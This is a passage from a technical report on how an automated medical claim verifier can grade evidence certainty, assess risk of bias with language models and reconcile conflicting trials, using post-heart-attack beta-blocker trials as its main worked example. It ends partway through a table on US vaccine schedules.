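Publication bias is the hardest of the five for a verifier to detect, because the evidence is missing from its corpus. One study examined 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency judged 38 of them positive, and 37 of those were published. It judged the other 36 negative or questionable, and of these, 22 were never published and 11 were published as positive. A verifier might find the unpublished trials by searching trial registries.

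Observational evidence can also move up. If a treatment at least doubles or halves a risk, confounding is unlikely to explain the whole effect, and Core GRADE users consider raising the rating by one level. For a fivefold change, they consider two levels. The odds of sudden infant death were 4.46 times as high for babies who slept on their fronts as for babies who slept on their backs, which justifies one level. An effect that grows with the dose is another reason to rate up, though the coffee studies had that pattern too. BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?* also allows rating up when any remaining confounding would have made the effect look smaller than it is, but Core GRADE drops this reason. Reports on a series of treated patients, like the one on dorvane, start at low and almost always end at very low because they have no untreated patients for comparison.

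A verifier should rate the evidence for each outcome separately, because a single quality score per paper would hide differences between outcomes. If patients in a trial know which treatment they got, their reports of pain may be biased, but the count of deaths won't be. The same trial can therefore give high-certainty evidence on survival and low-certainty evidence on pain. The standard summary table in a Cochrane review has a separate row for each important outcome, up to seven, as Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues explain in Cochrane's handbook for reviewers.

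### Steroids for pneumonia, from start to final rating

*Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses a review of corticosteroids for pneumonia to explain imprecision. The pooled trials found 29 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, with a 95% confidence interval (the range in which the true effect plausibly lies) of 6 to 52 fewer.

These are absolute effects, which matter more to patients than relative ones. The change in risk is

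risk difference = baseline risk × (relative risk − 1)

A drug that halves the risk of death prevents 10 deaths per 1,000 if the baseline risk is 2%, and 200 per 1,000 if it is 40%.

The evidence comes from randomized trials, so its confidence rating starts at high. If the trials raise no concern about bias, inconsistency, indirectness or missing studies, only imprecision is left to consider, and the rating depends on which claim is being assessed.

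| Claim | Threshold (deaths prevented per 1,000) | Does the interval of 6 to 52 cross it? | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steroids prevent some deaths | 0 | No | High |
| Steroids prevent at least 5 deaths per 1,000 | 5 | No | High |
| Steroids prevent at least 10 deaths per 1,000 | 10 | Yes | Moderate |

The thresholds of 5 and 10 are possible values for the minimal important difference, the smallest effect that patients would consider important. Two careful raters can reasonably disagree about this value and so rate the same evidence differently.

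For length of stay, results from the three better trials (1,288 patients, 69% of the weight) differed from those of the weaker trials by more than chance would easily explain (P = 0.045). The reviewers therefore used only the better trials and didn't rate down for bias. Those trials found a reduction of 1.00 day, with an interval of 0.21 to 1.79 days. If nothing else is wrong, certainty is high that steroids shorten the stay by some amount. It would be moderate if patients cared only about reductions of at least half a day, because the interval includes smaller ones.

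When a verifier copies a rating from a review, the rating applies only to the claim the reviewers rated. For example, "steroids reduce deaths from pneumonia" and "steroids save at least one pneumonia patient in a hundred" rest on the same trials but deserve different levels of confidence.

### From certainty to a recommendation

Under GRADE, panels decide the strength of a recommendation separately from the certainty of the evidence. In *Core GRADE 7* (2025), Guyatt and colleagues advise a strong recommendation when a treatment's benefits clearly outweigh its harms and burdens, and a conditional one when the balance is less clear. Panels also consider what patients value and, when they advise on a whole population, matters such as cost and fairness. High certainty doesn't guarantee a strong recommendation. For example, some informed patients will refuse a cancer drug that certainly prolongs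 life but is also certainly very toxic.

Guideline panels should normally make strong recommendations only when certainty in the evidence is high or moderate. MAGICapp's guide *When to make strong recommendations based upon low or very low confidence* lists five exceptions, which it describes as situations in which the panel would have little regret if later evidence proved it wrong. One is a life-threatening emergency. For example, the evidence for using plasma or vitamin K to reverse the blood thinner warfarin in a patient who is bleeding into the brain is weak, but a panel can still strongly recommend it because the patient may otherwise die.

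A verifier has to separate claims about what to do from claims about what works. A strong recommendation to give vitamin K supports the claim "Doctors should give vitamin K", but not the claim "Studies have proved that vitamin K saves these patients". A verifier that took "strongly recommended" to mean "well proven" would wrongly accept the second claim.

Much guideline advice has little trial evidence behind it. Fanaroff, Califf and colleagues (2019) counted how many recommendations in cardiology guidelines had each level of evidence, on the A-to-C scales that the issuers use instead of GRADE. Of 2,930 recommendations from the two main American heart associations, 8.5% rested on several randomized trials or one large one, and 41.5% rested on expert opinion alone. Of 3,399 from the European Society of Cardiology, 14.2% rested on such trials and 54.8% on expert opinion alone. Masimov and colleagues'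 verifier checks claims against the European society's guidelines, so its verdict of "supported" often means only that the society's experts agree.

Expert advice can be reliable even when no trials support it. For example, nobody has thought a formal study of adrenaline for anaphylactic shock worthwhile, because patients did so badly without it and recover so quickly with it. But a verifier should still report what a recommendation is based on along with its verdict, since later trials have overturned some established practices.

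### Do the ratings predict later results?

If GRADE works, high-certainty estimates should change little as new studies appear, and low-certainty ones should change more. Gartlehner, Dobrescu and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Strength of Evidence Grades*, using topics on which Cochrane reviewers had eventually rated the evidence high. Two people graded each of 160 bodies of evidence as it stood before later studies appeared. They graded 17 high, 68 moderate, 51 low and 24 insufficient, the equivalent of very low. Gartlehner and colleagues then checked whether each estimate stayed stable as later studies were added, and compared the results with what people who write and use reviews had said they expected.

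In the study, only the moderate grade performed as expected. High-grade estimates were less stable than people had expected, and many of the low and insufficient grades appeared too strict. On an index where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, the grades scored between 0.56 and 0.58 at separating stable estimates from unstable ones, depending on the definition of stability.

This is poor performance, but the test has limits. It included only topics on which the evidence eventually became strong, which may have made the early low grades look too pessimistic. It also tested an American adaptation of GRADE, and it measured whether the estimate changed, whereas Core GRADE users now rate whether the true effect lies on one side of a threshold. If later trials cut the number of deaths prevented by steroids from 29 to 20 per 1,000, the estimate would have changed a lot, but the claim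 that steroids prevent at least 10 deaths per 1,000 would still be right. GRADE might score better on a test of that kind of rating.

For now, a verifier shouldn't convert the grades into probabilities, for example by treating "high" as 95% likely to be true. The grades are more useful as reasons to look further, because each comes with an explanation of what is wrong with the evidence.

Human raters also disagree. In the same study, agreement between the two graders was 0.56, which Gartlehner and colleagues call moderate. Raters disagree partly because GRADE leaves some cut-offs to the user. Guyatt and colleagues describe three reviews that required one, two and three serious flaws, respectively, before calling a study high risk. They would accept a cut-off of one or two and consider a higher number questionable, but they say no definitive cut-off exists because nobody knows how often a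 risk of bias produces bias. They ask reviewers to state and explain their choice, which makes a rating easier to check but not more accurate.

*Reorientation of the GRADE System*, a letter to the *BMJ*, objects that people often use GRADE to lend credibility to flawed studies instead of examining the trials closely. Core GRADE partly addresses this by setting aside weaker trials whose results differ from those of better ones, but this only helps if reviewers identify the weaker trials correctly.

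Another dispute concerns observational studies, which GRADE initially rates as low-certainty evidence however well researchers ran them. ROBINS-I instead assesses confounding study by study. Guyatt and colleagues reply that the two approaches should arrive at the same final rating, and that teams often misuse ROBINS-I because it is long and hard to understand. Their argument for simplicity is reasonable for human reviewers with limited time, but less persuasive for a machine that can answer a long questionnaire quickly and correctly.

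### How well AI rates risk of bias

Most research on automated rating covers only risk of bias, one of the five reasons to rate evidence down. The usual tool for trials is Cochrane's RoB 2, which has 22 questions in five areas: how the trial assigned patients, whether treatment departed from the plan, whether data are missing, how researchers measured the outcome, and whether they reported only some results. Flowcharts turn the answers into a label of low risk, some concerns or high risk for each area. The whole trial generally gets the label of its worst area. A trained reviewer needs at least half an hour per trial.

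In *ROBOTO2*, Chintalapati, Lai and colleagues (2025) built a system that finds relevant paragraphs in a trial report, has a language model answer each question and lets a human correct the answers. Ordinary code then applies the flowcharts. They used it on 276 trials in children, and the human raters replaced 42.4% of the model's answers. Without those corrections, the system would have labelled 101 trials high risk, while the raters gave that label to 47. Seeing the model's answers may have influenced the raters, so the gap could have been wider if they had worked independently.

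The model in that comparison was GPT-3.5, which is now very old. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given the full paper, did best of four models on 245 other trials that people had rated by hand, with an F1 score of 0.71. It too was more cautious than the human raters. The stronger models answered "no information" too often, and one cautious answer can change the label of a whole trial. But the human ratings are also uncertain, since two raters who independently assessed 20 trials had an agreement of only 0.40 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

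In a verifier, this much caution would cause false rejections, or needless abstentions, on claims that sound trials support.

*Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten newer models' ratings followed RoB 2's rules. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 98.88% on the simplest test, which was to answer follow-up questions when an earlier answer required it and skip them otherwise. But it was consistent from the first question to the final label in only 45.13% of assessments, and several open-weight models scored close to zero.

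Most of that fall comes from the middle step, where the model gives each area a label that should follow from its answers. Gemini's labels followed from its answers 95%, 58%, 88%, 97% and 99% of the time in the five areas. These rates multiply to about 47%, close to the overall result. The lowest rate, 58%, was for departures from planned treatment, the area with the longest chain of conditional questions.

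This is a serious problem for a model that does the whole assessment by itself, but it is easy to avoid. The flowcharts are fixed rules, so the model can answer the questions and a program can work out the labels, as in Chintalapati and colleagues' system. Wrong answers to the questions are harder to fix. In another part of the benchmark, the models had to rate risk and quote the text that justified the rating. Even when they found the passage that human experts had chosen, they gave the wrong label in 19% to 40% of cases. Between 32% and 48% of all their answers had the right label without a close match to the experts' passage. Huang and colleagues call these blind guesses, though some may have relied on other relevant text in the paper.

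The fixed rules are also useful in training. In *Beyond Outcome Verification*, Pronesti, Belz and Hou (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models to assess risk of bias, with a program checking each intermediate step against the rules. The program avoids a weakness of Med-PRM, whose step labels came from another language model that could be wrong. The trained models' F1 scores were up to 20% higher than those of leading models and 6.5% higher than with rewards for the final answer alone. Rules can establish that a label follows from the answers, but someone still has to check the answers against what the trial did.

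Clearer checklist questions may also help. In *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal*, van der Kuil, Coimbra and colleagues (2026) had five models apply a 21-item checklist for reporting a type of long-term study. Models and experts disagreed most on items with vague wording or "if so" conditions, and agreement rose when the researchers rewrote those items. Despite errors on single items, the models' total scores often ranked the studies in roughly the same order as the experts' scores, as long as the items with good agreement were kept. A verifier might therefore be better at judging which of two studies is stronger than at grading either one on its own.

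If a published review already has a GRADE rating for the same outcome, the verifier should use it, and rate the evidence itself only when no reviewer has covered the question.

### EvidenceGrade

Hundreds of thousands of clinicians use OpenEvidence's medical search engine. The company's EvidenceGrade feature rates evidence automatically and attaches a letter to each answer. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence launches medical AI copilot feature that grades medical evidence* gives the company's own account of how the feature works. The software first decides whether a question is suitable for grading. It then scores the retrieved papers for quality, certainty and relevance, using a model the company trained to weigh study design, consistency, precision and how directly the evidence applies.

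| Grade | Evidence behind the answer, according to OpenEvidence |
|---|---|
| A | The best achievable designs for the question, such as trials, rigorous reviews or well-run prospective cohorts, or current evidence-based guidelines with strong recommendations |
| B | Suitable designs with notable limitations, including observational evidence on a treatment |
| C | Narrative reviews or expert opinion, or better designs with several serious limitations |
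| D | Case reports, laboratory work or reasoning from biological mechanisms |
| U | No grade possible |

The company says it built on GRADE, but the two scales don't match. GRADE starts observational evidence on a treatment at low, while EvidenceGrade can give it a B, which the company describes as moderate. EvidenceGrade can also give guidelines an A because their recommendations are strong. A strong recommendation of vitamin K for a brain bleed could therefore earn an A, even though GRADE's developers use it as an example of a recommendation based on weak evidence. The company may have safeguards against this that it doesn't describe. It gives no figures on how often its grades match those of human experts, or on whether higher-graded answers hold up better over time.

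### Restricting search to approved sites

A simpler approach is to let the system search only sites that people already trust, without rating sources. *Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting* (Masanneck, Epping and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 130 questions based on the guidelines of the American Academy of Neurology. Three models from Perplexity, which combines language models with web search, answered each question four times with the whole web available and four times with only the academy's website and the site of its journals. Neurologists marked the answers without knowing which was which.

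| System | Correct, whole web | Correct, approved sites only |
|---|---|---|
| Sonar | 60% | 78% |
| Sonar-Pro | 80% | 88% |
| Sonar-Reasoning-Pro | 81% | 89% |

OpenEvidence, which searches its own index of medical literature, got 82% right.

The weakest model gained the most. Its odds of a better mark were half as high when it cited at least one non-professional source, such as a blog or news site. The strongest model's marks did not depend significantly on its sources. For the two stronger models, the share of answers marked wrong hardly changed, and the improvement came mostly from incomplete or slightly inaccurate answers becoming correct.

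These gains probably overstate how much a filter would help elsewhere, because the questions came from guidelines on the approved sites, so restricting the search pointed the models to the documents that contained the answers. Masanneck and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that OpenEvidence did about as well without the restriction. They suggest a fairer test, in which the questions come from American guidelines and the approved sites are European.

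A list of approved sites is also a crude measure of quality. A society's journals publish small studies as well as guidelines, and its website may keep old editions, so the verifier still has to check dates and rate what it finds. The list also excludes sources that could show a guideline to be wrong, such as a new trial in another journal, a regulator's safety warning or a retraction notice. If the verifier searched only one society's documents, it would find fewer conflicts, and its answers might seem more certain than the evidence justifies.

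Masanneck and colleagues propose choosing the approved sites separately for each question, based on the specialty and the kind of answer needed. It would be sensible for a verifier to add a second search outside the list, limited to evidence that is newer than the guideline or conflicts with it. The verifier could still exclude blogs and news sites, and it would have to rate only the few studies that might change its verdict.

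## Working out why sources disagree and combining them

A verifier's sources can all be in force, apply to the patient and come from well-run studies, and still disagree. The verifier should find out why before it combines them, because the right response depends on the cause. The sources may concern different patients, doses, comparisons or outcomes. Chance or bias may have distorted a result. Several documents may report the same study. Two organisations may accept the same evidence but weigh benefits and harms differently. Siding with the majority of documents or with the most official issuer is quicker, but often fails because it ignores the cause.

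### Beta-blockers after a heart attack

Beta-blockers slow the heart and lower blood pressure. Trials in the early 1980s made them standard treatment after a heart attack. Doctors now reopen most blocked arteries and patients get better drugs, so it is unclear whether beta-blockers still help people whose hearts pump normally after a heart attack. Doctors judge how well the heart pumps by the ejection fraction, the share of the blood in its main pumping chamber that leaves with each beat. A value of 50% or more counts as preserved, 40% to 49% as mildly reduced, and below 40% as reduced. Beta-blockers remain standard treatment below 40%.

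Several recent trials randomly assigned patients to take a beta-blocker or not soon after a heart attack. The results below come from *Beta-blockers after Myocardial Infarction with Normal Ejection Fraction* (Kristensen, Rossello and colleagues, 2025) and *Focused Update on Randomized Trials in Acute Coronary Syndromes*, a review that compares the two largest trials.

| Trial | Patients | Ejection fraction | Main endpoint | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
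|---|---|---|---|---|
| REDUCE-AMI | 5,020 | 50% or more | Death or heart attack | 0.96 (0.79 to 1.16) |
| REBOOT | 8,438 | Above 40% | Death, heart attack or hospital admission for heart failure | 1.04 (0.89 to 1.22) |
| BETAMI-DANBLOCK | 5,574 | 40% or more | Death, heart attack, heart failure, stroke, unplanned artery procedure or dangerous heart rhythm | 0.85 (0.75 to 0.98) |
| CAPITAL-RCT | About 800 | 40% or more | Death, heart attack, heart failure or other acute coronary illness | 0.75 (0.47 to 1.16) |

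A hazard ratio compares how quickly events occur in two groups. Here a value below 1 favours beta-blockers, and an interval that includes 1 means the result is compatible with no effect. BETAMI-DANBLOCK is a Norwegian trial and a Danish trial whose results were published together.

ABYSS tested whether patients who already took a beta-blocker could safely stop. According to NEJM Journal Watch (2024), the trial enrolled 3,698 patients with an ejection fraction of at least 40% and no recent cardiovascular event. The main endpoint was death, heart attack, stroke or hospital admission for a cardiovascular reason. It occurred in 23.8% of patients who stopped and 21.1% of those who continued, a hazard ratio of 1.16 (1.01 to 1.33) for stopping. The trial therefore failed to show that stopping was as safe as continuing. Most of the difference came from hospital admissions.

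Kristensen and colleagues then pooled the records of individual patients instead of published averages, so they could select the same kind of patient and apply the same endpoint across trials. They included 17,801 patients with an ejection fraction of at least 50% from the trials in the table. Death, heart attack or heart failure occurred in 8.1% of those assigned to beta-blockers and 8.3% of the others, a hazard ratio of 0.97 (0.87 to 1.07). *The prognostic impact of beta blockers in ischemic heart failure* reports a separate analysis of 1,885 patients with mildly reduced function, in which the drugs did help. The rates were 11% with beta-blockers and 14% without, a hazard ratio of 0.75 (0.58 to 0.97).

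Official advice is more favourable to the drugs than these results. The 2025 guideline from the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology, published after REDUCE-AMI but before REBOOT and BETAMI-DANBLOCK, gives beta-blockers its strongest recommendation, class I, whatever the ejection fraction. The European Society of Cardiology's 2023 guideline gives them a weaker class IIa (doctors should consider them) when the ejection fraction is not reduced. Jernberg (2026), in *Beta-blockers after myocardial infarction*, argues that guidelines should drop routine use when the ejection fraction is at least 50% and the patient has no other reason to take the drugs. Speakers at the European society's congress still took both sides in August 2026, in the debate *No more beta-blockers for post-myocardial infarction patients* (2026). Some advice may already have changed, since Gueta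 (2026), in *After a Heart Attack*, a report for the Israeli news site ynet, mentions new guidelines suggesting that not every patient needs the drugs.

### Why counting documents fails

*MedSEBA* (Vladika and Matthes, 2025) describes a system that answers medical questions from PubMed. It retrieves 50 papers and keeps the 20 closest in meaning to the question. GPT-4o then labels each paper as supporting the claim, refuting it or neutral, and a bar chart shows how many papers received each label. Ten people tried the system, and most found its labels sensible. Nobody tested whether the side with more papers was usually right. The chart is a reasonable way to warn readers that studies disagree, but a verifier shouldn't base its verdict on those counts.

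In the beta-blocker case, three of the four published results show no significant benefit and one shows a benefit. A majority vote gives "no benefit", which happens to match the pooled analysis for patients with preserved function but is wrong for patients with mildly reduced function. Two of the three published results that included such patients showed no significant benefit, yet pooling those patients' records showed a significant benefit.

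Vote counting misleads because it ignores the size of each effect and how precisely each trial measured it. Suppose two trials each find a hazard ratio of 0.80 with an interval of 0.62 to 1.03. Neither result is statistically significant, so a vote counter records two votes for "no effect". Pooling the trials gives a hazard ratio of 0.80 with an interval of 0.67 to 0.96, which is evidence of a benefit.

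The number of documents also depends on how often researchers publish. A search might return REBOOT's main report, a separate report on its results by sex, and *Effect of beta blockers in acute and chronic coronary syndromes* (2026), which splits the same trial's results into the first year and later years. It might also return the pooled analysis, to which REBOOT contributed more patients than any other trial, and Jernberg's editorial. The editorial adds no new data, but it is an informed opinion because Jernberg was an investigator on REDUCE-AMI and a senior author of the pooled analysis. Documents can also be mislabeled. A Spanish public repository holds a copy of the pooled analysis under a cover page that cites REBOOT's main report.

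### Grouping reports by study

The verifier should therefore first work out how many studies it has. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, tested whether language models do this. One of the claims they used was that the drug erenumab reduces how often people get migraines. They started with the main report of the STRIVE trial, then added either a later analysis of STRIVE or the main report of ARISE, a separate trial.

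The models did two tasks in separate calls with no shared memory. In one, they saw both additions and had to pick the one from an independent study. In the other, they saw a single addition, judged the claim and stated whether the new paper independently corroborated it.

In the first task, GPT-5.5 picked the independent trial in 10 of 10 calls for each of three claims about different drugs. In the second task, it wrongly credited the later report of the same trial as independent in 5 of 5 calls for each claim. It handled simpler repetition correctly in 45 of 45 calls, which covered exact copies and cases with no added evidence. The model could evidently recognise the shared trial when asked about it, but didn't use that knowledge when weighing the evidence.

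In two further sets of papers, on HIV and lung cancer, Krishna and colleagues showed the models trial identifiers and told them to combine reports by trial. GPT-5.5's errors then fell from 4 of 5 calls to 0 of 5 in both sets, and it still credited the independent trials. Two small models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B, made the error every time even with the instruction.

The evidence is limited because the researchers chose the claims themselves and used only three for the main result and two for the fix. Repeating calls with the same input reveals little about other inputs. The test also recorded whether a model counted a paper as independent, but a mistake about this may not change the verdict. For example, erenumab's effect on migraine is real even if a verifier overstates the number of trials supporting it. The error matters more when a claim depends on replication or when a calculation counts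 the same patients twice.

Most modern trials have a registration number, so a program can group reports of the same trial before the model reads them, without relying on the model's judgement. If the number is missing, the drug, hospitals, dates and number of patients usually identify the trial. The verifier should keep all the reports, since a later one may contain details on side effects or long-term results, but count them as one study. It should also record which trials a pooled analysis includes, so that it doesn't count REBOOT once alone and again as part of the pool.

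### Different patients, doses, comparisons and outcomes

Once the verifier has identified its studies, it should record who took part in each, what they received, what the comparison was and what the researchers measured. It can then compare these details with the claim. Many conflicts disappear at this point because the studies addressed different questions.

Differences in heart function between patients probably explain little of the disagreement between the beta-blocker trials BETAMI-DANBLOCK and REBOOT. *Treatment Effect of Beta-Blocker Therapy After Acute Myocardial Infarction* suggests that BETAMI-DANBLOCK found a benefit partly because it had more patients with mildly reduced function, the group that the drugs seem to help. In the data used for the pooled analysis, about 15% of its patients had an ejection fraction below 50%, compared with about 12% in REBOOT. If the drugs have the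 effects that the two pooled analyses found, this gap would change a trial's hazard ratio by only about 0.01, but the two trials' hazard ratios differed by 0.19.

The same review also suggests that beta-blockers had less to improve in REBOOT because its patients were more likely to take other protective drugs. This explanation is plausible, but comparing the two trials can't confirm it because they differed in many other ways. Before accepting an explanation, a verifier should check that the effect it describes is large enough to account for the disagreement, as well as in the right direction.

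The verifier should also check which patients a trial excluded. About half the people screened for BETAMI-DANBLOCK were ineligible despite having a suitable ejection fraction, mostly because they already needed beta-blockers for something else, such as an irregular heartbeat or uncontrolled blood pressure. The pooled result doesn't apply to them, so the verifier should set it aside if a claim concerns a patient with preserved function and an irregular heartbeat.

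Changing the dose of a treatment can reverse its effect. In one of Krishna and colleagues' test cases, older adults who took vitamin D with calcium had fewer falls in one study, while a single very large yearly dose of vitamin D led to more falls in another. The verifier can't give a single verdict on the claim "vitamin D prevents falls", so it should ask for a dose or judge the two regimens separately.

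ABYSS seems to contradict the pooled analysis because it made a different comparison and measured different outcomes. It compared stopping with continuing in people who had already taken the drug without major trouble for a median of nearly three years, so it offers little evidence on whether to start. A Korean trial described in the American College of Cardiology's *SMART-DECISION* (2026) also tested stopping, in 2,540 stable patients who had taken a beta-blocker for at least a year, and found that stopping was no worse. *Discontinuation of Beta-Blocker Therapy after Myocardial Infarction* reports the trial's hazard ratio as 0.80 (0.57 to 1.13). But the Korean trial's endpoint was death, heart attack or admission for heart failure, while ABYSS also counted other cardiovascular admissions. The two trials could both be right if stopping leads to more admissions for chest pain or high blood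 pressure without causing more deaths.

A summary can lose this kind of detail. Kristensen and colleagues say in one sentence that ABYSS found no effect on death, heart attack, heart failure or stroke. That sentence omits the broader group of hospital admissions that made up most of the difference. A verifier that relied on it would reject a correct statement of ABYSS's main result, so verifiers should take a trial's result from the trial's own report whenever they can.

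Language models may be fairly good at spotting clear mismatches between a study's patients and those in a claim. In three of Krishna and colleagues' test cases, the added study had a positive result but concerned the wrong patients. In one, the study covered a cancer drug given after a relapse, but the claim was about patients who had just finished their first treatment. GPT-5.5 ignored the irrelevant study in every call.

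### Chance and bias

Some disagreements remain after the verifier has matched the questions. The next possibility is chance. People often say that two trials conflict when one has a statistically significant result and the other doesn't, but the difference between them may itself be small. To test this, the verifier can compare the two results directly:

*z* = (ln HR<sub>1</sub> − ln HR<sub>2</sub>) / √(SE<sub>1</sub>² + SE<sub>2</sub>²)

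HR is the hazard ratio, ln is the natural logarithm, and SE is the standard error, which measures an estimate's uncertainty. For REBOOT and BETAMI-DANBLOCK, *z* is about 1.9. If the true effects were identical, a difference at least this large would occur about 6% of the time. The evidence of a real conflict is therefore weaker than the contrast between "no benefit" and "benefit" suggests, even before allowing for the trials' different endpoints.

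In the pooled analysis, where the patients and endpoint match, the trials' results differ less. Kristensen and colleagues report an *I*² of 20%. This estimates the share of variation between results that comes from real differences rather than chance, so most of the variation here looks like chance, though the estimate is imprecise with only five trials. When chance can explain the differences, the verifier should combine the results instead of choosing between them.

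When one result is biased, the verifier should not average it with a sound one, because the average will be biased too. In all the beta-blocker trials, patients and doctors knew who was taking the drug, and this might have affected decisions to admit someone to hospital or reopen an artery. BETAMI-DANBLOCK and ABYSS both counted outcomes that depend on such decisions, so they were more open to this bias than REDUCE-AMI, which counted only deaths and heart attacks.

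Another flaw is that between 11% and 18% of patients in the pooled trials switched groups within the first year, which made the groups more alike and would push the results towards no effect. Kristensen and colleagues point out that REBOOT's results were similar among patients who kept to their assigned treatment. They also repeated their analysis without REDUCE-AMI, the only trial in which no independent committee had checked the heart attacks and cases of heart failure, and again got 0.97. A verifier should look for checks like these before discounting a study.

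### Pooling, and what it can hide

The standard way to combine trials is inverse-variance pooling, which gives precise results more weight. The calculation uses logarithms because hazard ratios are multiplicative: halving and doubling a risk are equally far from no effect. The standard error comes from the published 95% interval:

SE = (ln upper limit − ln lower limit) / 3.92

Each trial's weight is *w* = 1 / SE². The pooled result is the weighted average of the logarithms:

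ln HR<sub>pooled</sub> = Σ(*w* × ln HR) / Σ*w*

Its standard error is 1 / √Σ*w*. These are the figures for the four published results:

| Trial | ln HR | SE | Weight | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REDUCE-AMI | −0.041 | 0.098 | 104 | 21% |
| REBOOT | 0.039 | 0.080 | 154 | 31% |
| BETAMI-DANBLOCK | −0.163 | 0.068 | 215 | 44% |
| CAPITAL-RCT | −0.288 | 0.230 | 19 | 4% |

The weighted average is −0.078, which converts back to a hazard ratio of 0.92, with an interval of 0.85 to 1.01. It looks as though beta-blockers probably prevent about 8% of events.

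The figure averages four different definitions of "events", so it doesn't estimate the effect on any outcome that a patient could have. The weights are also misleading. REBOOT had about 50% more patients than BETAMI-DANBLOCK but gets less weight, because BETAMI-DANBLOCK's six-part endpoint includes more events, which narrows its confidence interval. The trial with the broadest endpoint therefore has the most influence, whether or not its extra events are the ones that matter.

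Kristensen and colleagues report figures for matching patients and a matching endpoint across the trials. The hazard ratios for death, heart attack or heart failure in patients with preserved function were 1.09 in REBOOT, 0.97 in REDUCE-AMI, 0.79 in BETAMI, 0.92 in DANBLOCK and 0.92 in CAPITAL-RCT. Combining these with the same formula gives 0.97, with an interval of 0.87 to 1.07. BETAMI and DANBLOCK's combined share of the weight falls from 44% to 31%. The apparent benefit shrinks from 8% to 3%, well within what chance could produce. Both the patients and the endpoints changed between the two calculations, so the comparison doesn't show how much each change contributed.

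Adding ABYSS would make things worse. If someone inverted its hazard ratio, so that it compared continuing with stopping, and pooled it with the four published results, the combined figure would be 0.91, with an interval of 0.84 to 0.98. The arithmetic would be correct, but the result would be statistically significant evidence for a benefit that the matched analysis did not find.

Statisticians often use a random-effects model when trials differ. It assumes that the true effect varies from trial to trial, and usually gives a wider, more cautious interval. But it doesn't account for differences in what the trials measured, so it will still average a trial that counted strokes with one that didn't.

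A verifier should look for a published pooled analysis that matches the claim, and pool the studies itself only if none exists. It should then use a program for the arithmetic and include only studies with comparable patients, treatments and endpoints. If the endpoints differ, it can sometimes pool a component that all the trials reported, such as deaths. Otherwise it should report the results separately.

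### How well language models combine conflicting evidence

Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, built a test called MedEvidence from 100 Cochrane reviews. Each of its 284 questions asks whether an outcome is higher, lower or the same with one treatment compared with another. Models read the studies the reviewers had used and chose from five answers, including "uncertain effect" and "insufficient data". The best of 24 models, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviewers on 62.4% of questions and GPT-4.1 on 60.4%, though newer models may do better.

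DeepSeek V3 scored 92% on questions where every study, taken alone, supported the reviewers' answer, and 41% where none did. Polzak and colleagues conclude that models struggle to assess evidence critically and to stay sceptical of weak results. That is probably part of the explanation, but the comparison is partly circular, because the researchers judged whether a study agreed with the reviewers by having DeepSeek V3 answer the question from that study alone. If it misread the individual studies, the question would count as having little agreement, and the model would be likely to get it wrong anyway. Disagreement between studies also can't be the only difficulty, since no model reached 60% even on questions with a single study.

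The models were worst at recognising when the effect was uncertain, and tended to give a definite answer instead. Telling them to consider each study's design and level of evidence didn't solve the problem, and DeepSeek V3's accuracy fell by nearly 20% with the longer instructions. This is another reason to give the verifier an existing review, or to have it extract the numbers and let a program pool them.

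The order of the documents can also affect a model's answer. *HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2025) tested models on yes-or-no health questions, such as whether coffee helps people lose weight, using 920 pairs of documents that gave opposite answers.

| What GPT-4o saw | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No documents | 77.5% |
| Correct document only | 97.5% |
| Incorrect document only | 64.5% |
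| Both, correct one first | 94.5% |
| Both, incorrect one first | 81.1% |

Swapping the order of the same two documents changed GPT-4o's accuracy by 13 points. But among small medical models, BioMed-Llama-3.2-1B did better when the correct document came second, and order made almost no difference to Meditron3-8B. Putting the better source first therefore won't help every model. A verifier could instead run each check in both orders. If the verdict changes, it depends on something other than the evidence and shouldn't count. These accuracy results come from a test that was easier in one respect than the beta-blocker case, because one document in each pair was simply wrong.

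*When Evidence Contradicts* reports that contradictions between sources make answers worse, but its results are weaker than they first appear. Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues (2025) gave five models questions about medicines along with PubMed abstracts, then scored the answers by how many words they shared with official Australian leaflets. They report that scores fell by an average of 18.2% when the abstracts most similar to the question were replaced with those that most contradicted each other, but the scores in their results table imply a fall of about 12%.

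Contradiction probably doesn't explain most of that fall. The score also dropped by about 9% when the models received the abstracts that contradicted each other least, presumably because those were less relevant to the question than the most similar ones. With the most contradictory abstracts, the models scored only about 4% lower than with the least contradictory ones. Shared wording is also a poor measure of accuracy, since "take with food" and "do not take with food" share most of their words. The study shows that a search engine can return conflicting abstracts on the same medicine, but not how often they lead to wrong answers.

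### When official bodies disagree

Two organisations can read the same trials correctly and still give different advice. When REDUCE-AMI was the only large modern trial, its results were compatible with anything from 21% fewer events on beta-blockers to 16% more. A panel most worried about withdrawing a useful drug could reasonably keep recommending them, while one more worried about side effects and unnecessary pills could reasonably stop recommending them. Different values may partly explain why the American recommendation is stronger than the European one, though the two panels also worked at different times.

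US childhood vaccination schedules are a sharper example. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, and the American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP), the main professional society for children's doctors, published nearly identical schedules for decades, but the two diverged in 2025.

| Vaccine | CDC | AAP |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | From May 2025, healthy children get it if their parents and doctor decide on it | From August 2025, recommended for all children aged 6 to 23 months |
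| Hepatitis B at birth | From December 2025, an individual decision if the mother tests negative | Recommended for all newborns |
| Rotavirus and flu | From January 2026, an individual decision | Recommended for all children of eligible age |

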